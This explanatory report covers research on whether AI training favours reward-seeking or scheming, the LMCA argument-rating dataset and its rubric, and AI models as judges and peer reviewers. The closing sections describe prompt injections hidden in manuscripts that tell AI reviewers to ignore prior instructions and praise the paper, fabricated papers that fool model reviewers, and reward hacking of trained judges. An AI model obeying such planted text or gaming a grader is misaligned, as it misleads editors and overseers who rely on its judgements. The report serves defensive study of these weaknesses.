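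This is direct evidence that training can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but the results hold only for the kinds of task tested. They may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong writer vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training.

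The result also doesn't measure scheming. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both a model that wants reward for its own sake and one that seeks it as a means to something else. Only the second could be a schemer, and the experiment can't tell them apart. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect more of the first. A schemer's reasoning includes an extra step, that it should seek reward only while this serves its long-term goal. That step might disappear if the model never needs it in training.

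Other researchers are trying to measure what makes a trait spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common, partly to test the verbal arguments that have dominated the subject. The researchers confirmed that the framework holds for several training pipelines and models.

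*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and its simple mathematical model suggests that the original count may matter little. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to win, but with enough variety it still wins. To illustrate, suppose a habit starts out a million times rarer than its rival, and each round of training multiplies its relative frequency by 1.1. After about 145 rounds, the two are equally common. If the multiplier were 0.9, the habit would fade however common it was at the start. A counting argument could at most estimate the starting frequency, not the multiplier.

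### An invented passage about agency

Both of those arguments have enough content to be wrong. The following passage, invented as an example, doesn't:

> A reactive system answers its environment, while an agent answers to itself. As a system's model of the world deepens, its outputs eventually come to belong to it rather than merely being produced by it. Oversight that looks only at behaviour will miss this transition, because the behaviour can stay the same while its ownership changes. We should therefore stop asking what advanced systems do and start asking whose actions they are.

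The argument passes the first two steps of the restatement test. In plain words, its conclusion is that you can't tell from an AI's behaviour when it has become an agent. Many people would deny that, so it doesn't seem trivial.

The passage fails at the third step, which is to name a case that the claim rules out. A critic would need an AI that became an agent and whose behaviour showed it, but the passage doesn't explain what it means for outputs to "belong to" a system. Perhaps they belong to it when they depend on what it has learned about the world and not just on its immediate input. In that case the conclusion is false, because a tester can change what the system has learned, give it the same input and see whether its behaviour changes. If ownership is instead defined as something that never affects behaviour, the conclusion is true only because it repeats the definition.

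The passage also fails a dependence check. It reads just as well with "a conscious being" in place of "an agent", so nothing in it is specifically about agency.

There is a reasonable idea somewhere near it, that two systems can behave alike for a long time and still differ in a way that matters. A repaired version might read:

The more reliably a system finds another way to a result when something blocks the usual way, the more of an agent it is with respect to that result. For example, two delivery robots may behave identically while the corridor is clear, but when someone blocks it, one takes the lift and the other keeps pushing at the barrier. Testers have to block the corridor to see this difference.

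This is less exciting, but a critic can now find a counterexample. A river flows round a fallen boulder and still reaches the sea, but we don't usually think of a river as much of an agent. The author could reply that an agent must use information about the obstacle to choose its route. That requirement excludes the river and also predicts that a robot will do worse with its sensors covered. The idea is also not new. In 1890 William James observed that iron filings will press for ever against a card held between them and a magnet, whereas Romeo soon finds a way round a wall to reach Juliet.

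### Disagreement and progress after the tests

Asking for a case that the claim rules out was the most useful test of the coherence argument and the invented passage, though only someone who looked up the theorems could have found the gap in the first premise. The best test of the counting argument was to try the same reasoning on a problem with a known answer.

The people who applied these tests still disagree. Grace and Shah can both accept that coherence doesn't prove an AI will have goals and still disagree about how strong the pressure towards goals is. Carlsmith and the critics of counting arguments disagree about what to believe when you know very little, which philosophers of probability have long argued about. Rereading the arguments more carefully probably won't settle this second dispute, but measuring what training favours could make it matter less.

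The failed arguments were still useful. Thornley has since proposed training AI systems to have preferential gaps. An AI with no preference between running for a short time and running for a long one would have no reason to spend effort preventing its shutdown. Thornley suspects that researchers overlooked this option because they believed the coherence argument and assumed that an agent with gaps would be exploitable. Researchers could find the mistake because the argument had a definite premise they could look up.

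## Scoring arguments with a rubric and several raters

Two people can disagree about whether advanced AI will have goals and still agree that Shah's twitching robot is a good objection to the coherence argument. The LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset relies on this kind of agreement. It contains positions (texts that argue for something) and critiques (texts that object to them). People score the critiques without having to decide whether the positions are true.

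*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) argues that an argument is easier to judge than a conclusion, especially if the rater can see what it is replying to. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Bob might object that people's moral intuitions often depend on more than consequences, or that the view has problems when the amount of good is infinite. Both objections are sensible, but the second is nearly irrelevant if Alice has said she means only finite cases. A rater can see this without first deciding whether utilitarianism is correct.

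As evidence, Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but both sides often agree on which arguments are important. This is suggestive at best, since people can agree that an argument is important without agreeing on how good it is. The dataset also relies on the assumption that judging arguments helps people reach better conclusions. It usually should, but a conclusion can be true even if there is a good objection to the argument for it. Berkeley's objection to Newton's reasoning was correct and central, but the slopes Newton calculated were right.

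The dataset has grown since the 2025 paper. The newer figures come from Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*.

| | 2025 paper | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Ratings by all raters | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Critiques rated by Emery Cooper | 946 | 1,445 |

The number of ratings in 2025 is almost the same as the number of critiques in 2026, so the two are easy to confuse. The rubric and agreement study described below come from the 2025 paper.

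### The seven scores

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique succeed in refuting those claims? |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader pin down what the critique means? |
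| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to its argument? |
| Single issue | Does the critique keep to one point? |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

Centrality is roughly the fraction by which a critique, if correct, would lower the chance that a position's conclusion is true. Suppose that, according to a position, X and Y each independently have a 50 per cent chance of being true, and Z follows from either one, so Z has a 75 per cent chance. If a critic shows that X is false, the chance of Z falls to 50 per cent, which is a third less than before, so the critique's centrality is about 1/3. A critique that attacks both X and Y has a centrality of 1.

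Strength works the same way for the claims under attack. Multiplying centrality by strength shows how far the critique refutes the whole position. The rater starts from this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity and mistakes to get the overall score. A critique that perfectly refutes the position but is full of waffle and errors might get only 0.5.

Correctness is scored separately from centrality. If the referee who told the Bogdanovs about missing commas was right every time, those comments would get 1 for correctness and 0 for centrality. A dense but rigorous proof can score 1 for clarity, because the score doesn't measure ease of reading. In the rubric's example, a complaint that the position "doesn't engage with the nuanced complexities of the issue" is dead weight unless the critic says which complexities and why they matter. The single-issue score describes the critique but doesn't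 measure its quality.

Several rules stop critics from getting credit too easily. An appeal to authority, such as "most philosophers think dualism is false", adds nothing to a critique's strength. Nor does a point that is "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position would know it and hold the position anyway. If someone recommends a policy for its advantages, the objection "it could have other downsides" scores 0 unless the critic names one.

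Another rule tells raters to read the position fairly literally and, if it is ambiguous, to give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. This protects authors from hostile misreadings, but it could also protect a motte and bailey, in which an author moves between a bold claim and a dull one. A critic who refutes only the bold claim may get a low score. A panel that uses this rubric should therefore settle which claim the author is defending before scoring.

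### Aunt Dahlia and the is–ought gap

Many philosophers think that no set of purely factual premises can prove that anyone ought to do something. One position in the dataset claims to have a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The word does appear there, but only in a description of what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks nobody ever ought to do anything could accept the premise and conclude she is mistaken. All three raters gave this critique 1 for centrality, because it attacks the main claim, and between 0 and 0.1 for strength. Their overall scores were 0, 0 and 0.05.

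A better critique disputes the second premise. For the argument to work, this premise has to imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it. That is a claim about what we ought to do, so the premises aren't purely factual. The same raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

The two critiques have the same target and the same general complaint, and they open with nearly the same words. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model released in 2025, gave the bad one 0.9 overall. It reasoned that the first premise "smuggles in normative content". To say how large a mistake this was, Cooper and colleagues use a weighted loss, which adds up the gaps between two raters' scores:

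loss = 0.5 × (gap in overall) + 0.2 × (gap in centrality × strength) + 0.1 × (gap in clarity) + 0.1 × (gap in correctness) + 0.05 × (gap in dead weight) + 0.05 × (gap in single issue)

Each gap is the absolute difference between the two scores. If the human rater scores clarity below 0.5, the loss is the average of only the overall and clarity gaps, since scores for a critique that nobody can understand don't mean much.

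Emery Cooper gave the bad critique 0 for overall, strength and correctness. Opus 4 gave it 0.9, 0.9 and 1. They agreed on everything else, including a centrality of 1, so the model's loss was

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73

The model's mistake here was among its worst in the dataset. For comparison, the two other human raters, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen, had losses of 0.02 and 0.045 against Cooper.

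The formula multiplies centrality by strength because raters often divide the credit for a critique differently between the two. One position is that elections should use approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it supposedly spares them from voting strategically. A critique describes a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If C has no chance, this voter does best to vote only for A, which is a strategic choice. Cooper gave the critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Lukas Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave it 0.35 overall.

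### Six people rate the same critiques

To find out how far raters agree, the team randomly selected 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all of them, Lukas Gloor rated the first 43, and Finnveden rated the first 23. At first, nobody saw anyone else's scores. The raters then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were told to change a score only for a reason to do with the argument, not just because others disagreed.

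The table shows each group of ratings' average loss against the final average, from the closest rater to the furthest.

| | First ratings | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All 52 critiques | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Only those that all six people rated | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.044 to 0.065 |

Two raters who differ by 0.2 on the overall score and by 0.2 on the product, but agree about everything else, would have a loss of 0.14. Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner had average losses of 0.139, 0.151 and 0.159 against Cooper's first ratings, each averaged over all the critiques that rater shared with Cooper. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was further from Cooper, at about 0.21.

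The figures after discussion slightly overstate agreement, because the average includes each rater's own final scores. Unlike Cohen's kappa, the loss also does not correct for chance agreement. The average overall score in the dataset is only a bit over 0.3, so two raters who gave low scores to nearly everything would often have similar scores even if neither read carefully.

Before the meetings, Cooper went back over nearly all her own ratings, and her loss against the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the ratings of model judges while she did this, but the team's impression was that rereading had helped much more. She therefore made most of her progress towards the group before she had heard any of their arguments, which is hard to explain as giving in to pressure. This suggests that a panel should reread before it meets.

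The discussion reduced nearly all the large disagreements to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters. In one case, the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true. The project's main thesis predicts this, but it is only one example, and the raters had just spent hours talking to each other.

### Why the raters disagreed

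Three disagreements stayed large. In one, the raters read the text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible. Differences of interpretation were perhaps the biggest source of persistent disagreement in the dataset. One position was a blog post by Oesterheld, and readers disagreed even about its intended conclusion. An objection to one of the post's opening assumptions was either central or a side issue, depending on what the reader took that conclusion to be.

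The dispute over Hsu's paper would raise the same difficulty. Oppenheim's objection, that the criterion tests for nonlocality, is central if the paper claims that nonlinearity causes the trouble, but it matters little to Kajuri's narrower claim that a particular theory fails. Two referees could agree about all the physics and still give the objection very different scores.

Some vague critiques hinted at a good objection that the rater already knew. Raters had to decide how much credit to give for an idea the critic might not have had. This came up most with critiques written by language models, which sometimes made a correct point "by accident" and then showed in the next sentences that they had not understood it. Cooper and colleagues suggest using positions that only a detailed critique can answer, because raters can too easily read a simple point into vague text.

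Raters also made different assumptions about background knowledge. One position they scored was that choosing a deaf embryo in IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. A critique of it relied on a "person-affecting" view, on which an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. By this reasoning, choosing the embryo makes nobody worse off, because the deaf child would not otherwise have existed. Many people find this persuasive at first, but philosophers have well-known objections to such views. A rater could score the critique as a newcomer would see it or in light of those objections. The team tried to balance the two but didn't always agree on how.

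Discussion also didn't resolve a second disagreement, which was about whether a position had already taken the critique's point into account. The position was that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, moving households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Kastner gave the critique 0.70 overall and Oesterheld gave it 0.13. Anyone who proposes to relocate families by force presumably knows that this overrides their choices, but may not have thought about how much those choices matter.

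The other unresolved case depended on intuition. The position is that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique's example is two people without legs, one born that way and one whose legs the government had removed at birth. Its objection is that it seems odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Three raters gave the critique overall scores between 0.70 and 0.78, and Cooper gave it 0.35.

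Such cases limit the thesis, because people's intuitions often match the conclusions they favour. The thesis also helps little when a critique simply denies a contested premise, such as that God exists, because the rater then has to judge the conclusion. The team found that both problems caused much less disagreement than interpretation did, but accepted that other raters might have had a different experience.

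Finally, when two raters both scored a critique's strength between 0.2 and 0.8 and differed by less than 0.3, they sometimes couldn't find any reason for the disagreement, so a panel shouldn't read much into the difference between 0.5 and 0.6. When one rater gave 0.01 and the other gave 0.1, there usually was a reason.

### One main rater and a small circle

Cooper has rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the current dataset and is the only rater for many of them. For those critiques, scoring well means agreeing with Cooper. The five other raters in the 2025 paper each checked between 25 and 211 critiques. Four of the six raters, including Cooper, now work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they wrote some of the critiques themselves.

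Another problem with these self-written critiques is that someone who had learned to tell them from model-written ones by style could get a decent score without following the arguments. The long self-written critiques are nearly always strong and have a recognisable style, while the model-written ones, about half of the 2025 dataset, are disproportionately weak. The raters weren't shown where a critique came from, but they could often tell.

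The weak critiques aren't a fair sample of what models write, either. According to *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up from August 2026, the team had used model judges to select many of them, so they include unusually many that such judges overrate. In the same follow-up, the researchers reworded the critiques to check whether style affected a model judge's ratings, and the ratings hardly changed. The same check would work on human raters, who could score a reworded set without knowing which version anyone else had seen.

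*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), by an outside group, used 763 human-written critiques of 287 positions, which removed the contrast between human and model writing. It still scored its models against a single reference rater.

The 2026 version of LMCA reports a simpler figure than the weighted loss: the correlation between a model's overall scores and the average human scores, multiplied by 100. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's creators estimate from the agreement among their raters that even an ideal judge would score only about 85. That estimate accounts for noise in the ratings but not for a mistake that all the raters share.

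### Whether agreement means that the raters are right

Raters may agree closely because they have all seen what is wrong with an argument, or only because they have picked up the same habits.

*‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) reports that after discussion, grant reviewers agreed more within their own panel but less across panels. The study put 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health into four panels, which reviewed applications from the same pool of 25. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Discussion raised the average alpha within panels from 0.09 to 0.67, while alpha between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05.

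One application shows how this can happen. The scale runs from 1 for the best applications to 9 for the worst. In each of two panels, the three assigned reviewers first gave the application an average of 3.0. After discussion in the first panel, each of them announced a 4. The chair remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that "four is a very high score", and all three changed to 5. In the second panel, the assigned reviewers' average stayed at 3.0.

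LMCA's raters had a detailed rubric and an instruction to resist this kind of pressure, so they may have done better, but there was only one group of them. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) say in *Why do reviewers disagree?* that the most direct way to test panel decisions is to send the same applications to independent panels, and that funders usually find this too expensive. Running the same test on a dataset of short critiques could cost much less.

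An easier test is to add a new rater. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that three experienced annotators gave the same answer 62 per cent of the time when asked whether a text expressed stigma. When a newcomer joined two of them for the next round, agreement fell to 39 per cent. The newcomer saw stigma in 67 per cent of the texts, while the other two saw it in 30 and 25 per cent. One newcomer is weak evidence, and this one may have needed more training. Still, the experienced annotators had apparently been relying on something the newcomer didn't share. For LMCA, the best newcomer would be a philosopher from a different tradition, who would get the rubric but none of the earlier discussions.

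Neither test can rule out a mistake that nearly everyone makes, so the raters also need some cases with a known answer. The Aunt Dahlia case comes close, because anyone can check that a person may accept the first premise and reject every "ought". As with referees, an experimenter could break one step of a sound critique and see whether the scores fall. Old disputes that experiments or proofs have since settled would also help, if the raters don't recognise them. There is no reason to trust raters who do badly on such cases, and even those who do well might do badly on harder ones.

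### A protocol for a review panel

A panel reviewing a paper can use LMCA's rubric by treating the paper as the position and the panel's objections as the critiques. In *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022) recommend running peer review with a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The members of a diverse group, typically three to seven people, judge privately, discuss their reasons without having to agree, and judge again. A coordinator then combines their scores mathematically.

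The procedure has helped groups predict which published findings will hold up when someone repeats the study. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used it to score emerging issues, where there was no answer to check. Marcoci and colleagues say nobody has yet shown how much it would improve peer review. The procedure and what happened in LMCA together suggest the following steps for a panel of five, at least one of whom works outside the author's circle.

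1. The coordinator states the paper's conclusion and premises in plain words and lists the background knowledge that the panel may assume. The author corrects this summary.
2. Each panellist privately writes two or three objections, with one issue in each. The coordinator merges duplicates, rewords them all in the same plain style, removes the names and slips in one objection with a known mistake.
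3. After practising on a few examples such as Aunt Dahlia, the panellists score every objection privately. They reread their scores before the meeting and change any that now look wrong.
4. The panel discusses only the objections whose overall scores differ by more than 0.3. Panellists give their reasons and keep their numbers to themselves. They start with how each of them read the passage and what they took to be priced in.
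5. Everyone scores again in private. The coordinator averages the results and reports both rounds, along with the reasons of anyone who still disagrees.
6. The author answers the objections that scored above 0.5, and the panel rescores them in the light of the answers.
7. For about one paper in ten, a second panel repeats the whole process without speaking to the first.

The thresholds are only sensible starting points. Panellists can also give a lower and an upper bound with each overall score, as raters did in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*. A wide range shows the editor that the panellist is unsure, which a score of 0.5 alone does not.

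Five people may be too few for a close decision. Hesselberg and colleagues analysed data from four Norwegian research funders and estimated the reliability of a single review, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications themselves. If that share is r, the reliability of an average of k independent reviews is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

At the funder with the most reliable reviews, r was 0.29, so five reviews would give a reliability of 0.67. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take eight reviews there and fourteen at the funder with the least reliable reviews. A panel that judges one objection at a time might need fewer people, because that task is narrower than judging a whole research plan, but it should measure its own reliability before assuming so.

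Hesselberg and colleagues also found that consistently harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for very little of the disagreement. Most of it came from particular applications, or from how a particular reviewer read one. They expect clearer criteria and worked examples to help only modestly. This is a reason to work on the plain summary and the practice cases instead of correcting individual panellists.

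A paper that matters is worth the time this takes. LMCA's raters took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short position and critique, and *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* mentions ratings that took more than half an hour. If five people score eight objections at ten minutes each, they will spend nearly seven hours in total. At the pace of LMCA's meetings, discussing all eight would take a little over an hour, and reading the paper properly would take longer than either the scoring or the discussion.

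An editor shouldn't average the scores of different objections, because a paper refuted by one objection is still refuted even if it survives seven weak ones. Similarly, under the rubric, adding a failed argument to a critique doesn't normally weaken a good argument already in it. Averaging across panellists can also make a serious objection look minor. If one panellist gives an objection 0.9 and four give it 0.2, the average is only 0.34. The one may have noticed something the four missed, as Oppenheim did with Hsu's paper on a second look, so the editor should read that panellist's reasons before relying on the average.

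Low scores for every objection don't show that a paper is good. "An agent's behaviour depends on the agent and on its circumstances" would draw only low-scoring objections, because nobody can refute it. The rubric has no score for a position that is true and trivial, so the panel has to catch such a position in the first step, when it sees the conclusion in plain words.

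## Using AI models as judges

A panel of five people needs nearly seven hours to score eight objections to a paper. A model judge, which is a language model that rates arguments or papers, can score them in minutes. It gets the position, the critique and the rubric, just as a human rater does, and usually writes out some reasoning before giving its scores. Cooper and colleagues found that adding a few human-scored examples to the prompt can make models reason more thoroughly.

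Since nobody has an answer key, researchers check a judge against human scores. One of LMCA's measures tests only whether the judge ranks critiques of the same position in the same order as the human scores do. Suppose a person scores three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the judge scores them 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2. The judge has reversed the first two, which the person scored 0.4 apart, but has ordered the other two pairs correctly. Its error is 0.4 divided by the three pairs, or about 0.13. In 2025 GPT-5 had an average error of 0.080, the lowest of any model tested, compared with 0.173 for random scores. The small model GPT-4.1 nano did no better than random.

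A model can put work in a sensible order and still score it too high or too low. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models' ratings of 631 debate speeches, on a scale of 1 to 5, with ratings from 15 people per speech. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. Qwen-72B, for example, gave speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 model, an average of about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. Claude Opus 4.5 was too lenient when it judged counterexamples, accepting nearly twice as many as human raters did. So an editor who asks a model for the best ten papers out of fifty may get a sensible list, but one who asks which papers deserve at least 3 out of 5 could get almost all of them or almost none.

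### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined three tests into the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA counts for 60 per cent of it, and a test of consistency and a test of decision theory count for 20 per cent each. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing. Since LMCA's ceiling is about 85, the highest score to expect on the whole index is about

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

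Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on 10 August, at 73.6, give or take 2.1. Scores had risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Newer models have come out since then, but a model that is better at other things isn't always a better judge. For example, Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash led their companies' models on many other benchmarks but not on this index.

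The decision theory test, DTBench, has little room left to measure improvement. Its questions are about agents whose choices someone can predict, or who deal with copies of themselves. Suppose you and an exact copy of you must each either take $1 or give the other $10, and the copy always does what you do. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a reason to give, but they agree that you will end up with $10 if you give and $1 if you take. According to Epoch AI, DTBench has 407 scored questions with a right answer and 130 unscored questions about attitudes. Random guessing gets 40 per cent of the scored questions right, and Fable 5 got 98 per cent.

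A model with perfect scores for decision theory and consistency would get 40 on the index even if it were hopeless at judging arguments. The LMCA score is therefore more useful than the total for choosing a judge. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach LMCA's ceiling around August 2027. Beyond that point the test can't be used to identify a better judge, because a model would lose points for noticing a flaw that all the raters had missed.

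### Checking a judge for consistency

The third test, ACCoRD, needs no human opinion about the question. It puts related questions to separate copies of a model and checks whether the answers fit together. One rule is that

P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

Suppose one copy of a model gives a 20 per cent chance that some AI systems are conscious, and another gives a 30 per cent chance both that some are conscious and that deleting them would be wrong. The second claim can't be more likely than the first, because the first is true whenever the second is. At least one of the two numbers must be wrong, and you can tell this without knowing anything about consciousness.

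Models wrote nearly 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types. The index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved themselves.

A model's answers can't all be right if they contradict each other, but they can be consistent and still be false. A model that was certain the Earth is flat, and answered every related question accordingly, could satisfy all the constraints. A high consistency score therefore removes one reason to distrust the model but doesn't show that its judgement is good.

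A reviewer can run a small version of this test on a single paper by asking one copy of a model how likely it is that the paper's argument is sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. The reviewer then asks another copy how likely it is that the conclusion is true. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, so the second number should be at least as high as the first. If it is lower, the reviewer has little reason to trust the model's opinion of this paper.

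### Training a judge on expert scores

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to improve a judge with LMCA's own ratings. The researchers had Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, answer with a single digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. The model assigns a probability to each digit, and they used the probability-weighted average as its rating. If it gave 7 and 8 a 50 per cent chance each, for example, the rating was 7.5. They then trained the model to put most of its probability on or near the expert's score. Experts can supply scores for training far more easily than they can write examples of good reasoning.

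Before training, the model's scores were much too high. The table covers the critiques in one test set that the expert scored 0.1 or less. The model had not seen any of these critiques in training.

| Worthless critiques | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before | Scored 0.9 or more after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

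Across five splits of the data, training closed about half the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8. The training used only a few hundred rated critiques, and in one follow-up Qwen improved much more when the researchers trained it for longer.

The difference between 29 and 10 per cent may come partly from how the researchers selected the model-written critiques, and not only from the untrained model falling for fluent, confident writing. Their selection favoured critiques that judges overrate, though they consider this effect fairly weak because nobody had chosen the critiques to fool Qwen in particular. The percentages also represent only about 17 and 4 critiques respectively.

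When the researchers reworded the critiques, the trained model kept its advantage over the untrained one. The untrained model gave the reworded critiques nearly the same scores as the originals, which counts against the idea that wording alone had misled it. The results were less clear in Mandarin translation, where the trained model did worse than the untrained one in two of the five divisions. The researchers suspect that they stopped training too early, because longer training substantially lowered the error in Mandarin in the one division where they tried it. But the trained model was already ahead there, so it isn't clear that longer training would help in the two where it was behind.

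A judge could still rely on some feature that rewording doesn't remove. If good critiques in the dataset usually contain a concrete example, a model might learn to reward examples whether or not they work. A stricter test would use a set of pairs like the two Aunt Dahlia critiques, which look alike although only one succeeds. It would show whether a judge's score depends on the step that makes one critique succeed and the other fail.

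The researchers hope to use judges like this to train models to argue better, but expect reward hacking to be a major problem. The model would produce whatever the judge scores highly, including things the judge overrates. A judge that scores human-written critiques accurately may still misjudge critiques that a model has written to score well.

### Whether it helps a judge to reason first

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that extended reasoning, the "thinking" that some models do before they answer, made little difference to the models' ratings. With it, Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, but both changes were within the margin of error. The researchers' best guess was that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

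In the 2026 experiment, reasoning before giving a number had a larger effect on Opus 4.8, reducing its error by almost a quarter, from 0.065 to 0.050. The untrained Qwen's error fell only from 0.108 to 0.100.

The two experiments made different comparisons, so they don't establish that newer models have learned to reason about philosophy. The 2025 models wrote out an analysis of each critique even with "thinking" turned off, so that experiment tested whether additional reasoning helped. The 2026 experiment compared some reasoning with none. It was also small, and it averaged three answers with reasoning but eight without. It may simply be that a judge benefits from working through the critique once and gains little from reasoning for longer. Sternlicht and colleagues found something similar with debate speeches, where asking for an explanation slightly improved most of the larger models and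 made some small ones worse.

More reasoning also doesn't help if it goes wrong at the start. Opus 4 wrote several paragraphs of analysis before it overrated the bad Aunt Dahlia critique, but the analysis built on a mistake about the first premise.

### Papers built to fool an AI reviewer

Authors who know that a model will judge their paper can write for the model. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-5 write machine-learning papers without doing any experiments. GPT-5 invented the data, drew the graphs and used one or more of five tricks to make each paper convincing. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed the papers.

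The researchers used 200 real submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, to set two pass marks. At the stricter mark, the model reviewers would accept about the same share of real papers as the conference did, 32 per cent. Papers above the lenient mark had at least an even chance of acceptance by the conference's human reviewers.

| What the fake paper did | Accepted, stricter mark | Accepted, lenient mark | At least one reviewer doubted its integrity |
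|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed huge improvements | 67% | 82% | 40% |
| Compared itself only with convenient rivals | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| Added elaborate statistics | 54% | 70% | 32% |
| Had very polished presentation | 44% | 59% | 31% |
| Hid a gap in a proof | 35% | 54% | 34% |
| All five | 52% | 69% | 52% |

Even the least successful trick got fake papers accepted about as often as real ones. The AI reviewers also accepted papers they had flagged as suspect. o3 flagged integrity concerns in 38 per cent of the papers that claimed huge improvements, but still scored a third of those high enough for acceptance. o4-mini flagged far fewer, and accepted every one of those.

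Asking the models to look for fabrication didn't help much. The best result on a set of 50 real and 50 fake papers came from o3, which classified 67 per cent correctly while also writing a review. When asked only to detect fakes, o3 caught 98 per cent of them but also flagged 84 per cent of the real papers as fake. Adding the fabrication check to the ordinary review raised the acceptance rate at the stricter mark from 28 to 44 per cent. Jiang and colleagues call this paradoxical, but half of the papers were real, so some of the extra acceptances may have been correct.

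These models are now old, and the experiment had no human reviewers for comparison. People might have done badly too, since invented data can look just like real data on the page, as it did to the journals that published the grievance studies papers. The hidden gap in a proof is the most relevant trick for conceptual work, because a careful reader could find it in the text. The model reviewers accepted between a third and a half of the papers with such a gap.

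### Hidden instructions and honest-looking rewrites

Some authors have tried the cruder method of hiding instructions to an AI reviewer in their papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 cases on arXiv. In most, the authors told the model to ignore its previous instructions and write only a positive review. In three, they supplied a detailed outline of the praise they wanted.

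It isn't clear that the simplest version worked. In a small test described in *Publish to Perish* (2025), GPT-4o mentioned weaknesses despite a request not to. The request for a positive review had no visible effect either, because GPT-4o rated the papers very highly without it. Giving high ratings by default is a poor defence against manipulation. More careful tests since then have found that such instructions can work, and *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that current models are still vulnerable.

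The design of a reviewing system matters, as well as the model it uses. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) planted instructions in papers and found that they only mildly affected some scores from two of the systems tested. This may be partly because one of these systems combines the reviews with a second model, which never receives the planted text. That system's review form also has a section for the paper's limitations, which the planted instructions didn't mention. An editor can copy both features and also remove hidden text before a model reads the paper. Most conferences reject a paper outright if they find such instructions in it.

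Authors can also raise their scores without breaking any rule. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes one method, "paper laundering," in which the author asks a model to rewrite the paper once, with no hidden instructions and no particular reviewer in mind, and AI reviewers then score it higher. Authors can admit to this because conferences allow them to improve their writing with AI.

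*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) goes further and uses the AI reviewer's own feedback to raise a paper's score. A program edits the presentation but not the scientific content, submits the paper to the reviewer, keeps the changes that help, and repeats. The paper proposes that nobody should automate reviewing until such edits no longer systematically raise scores, which seems a reasonable minimum.

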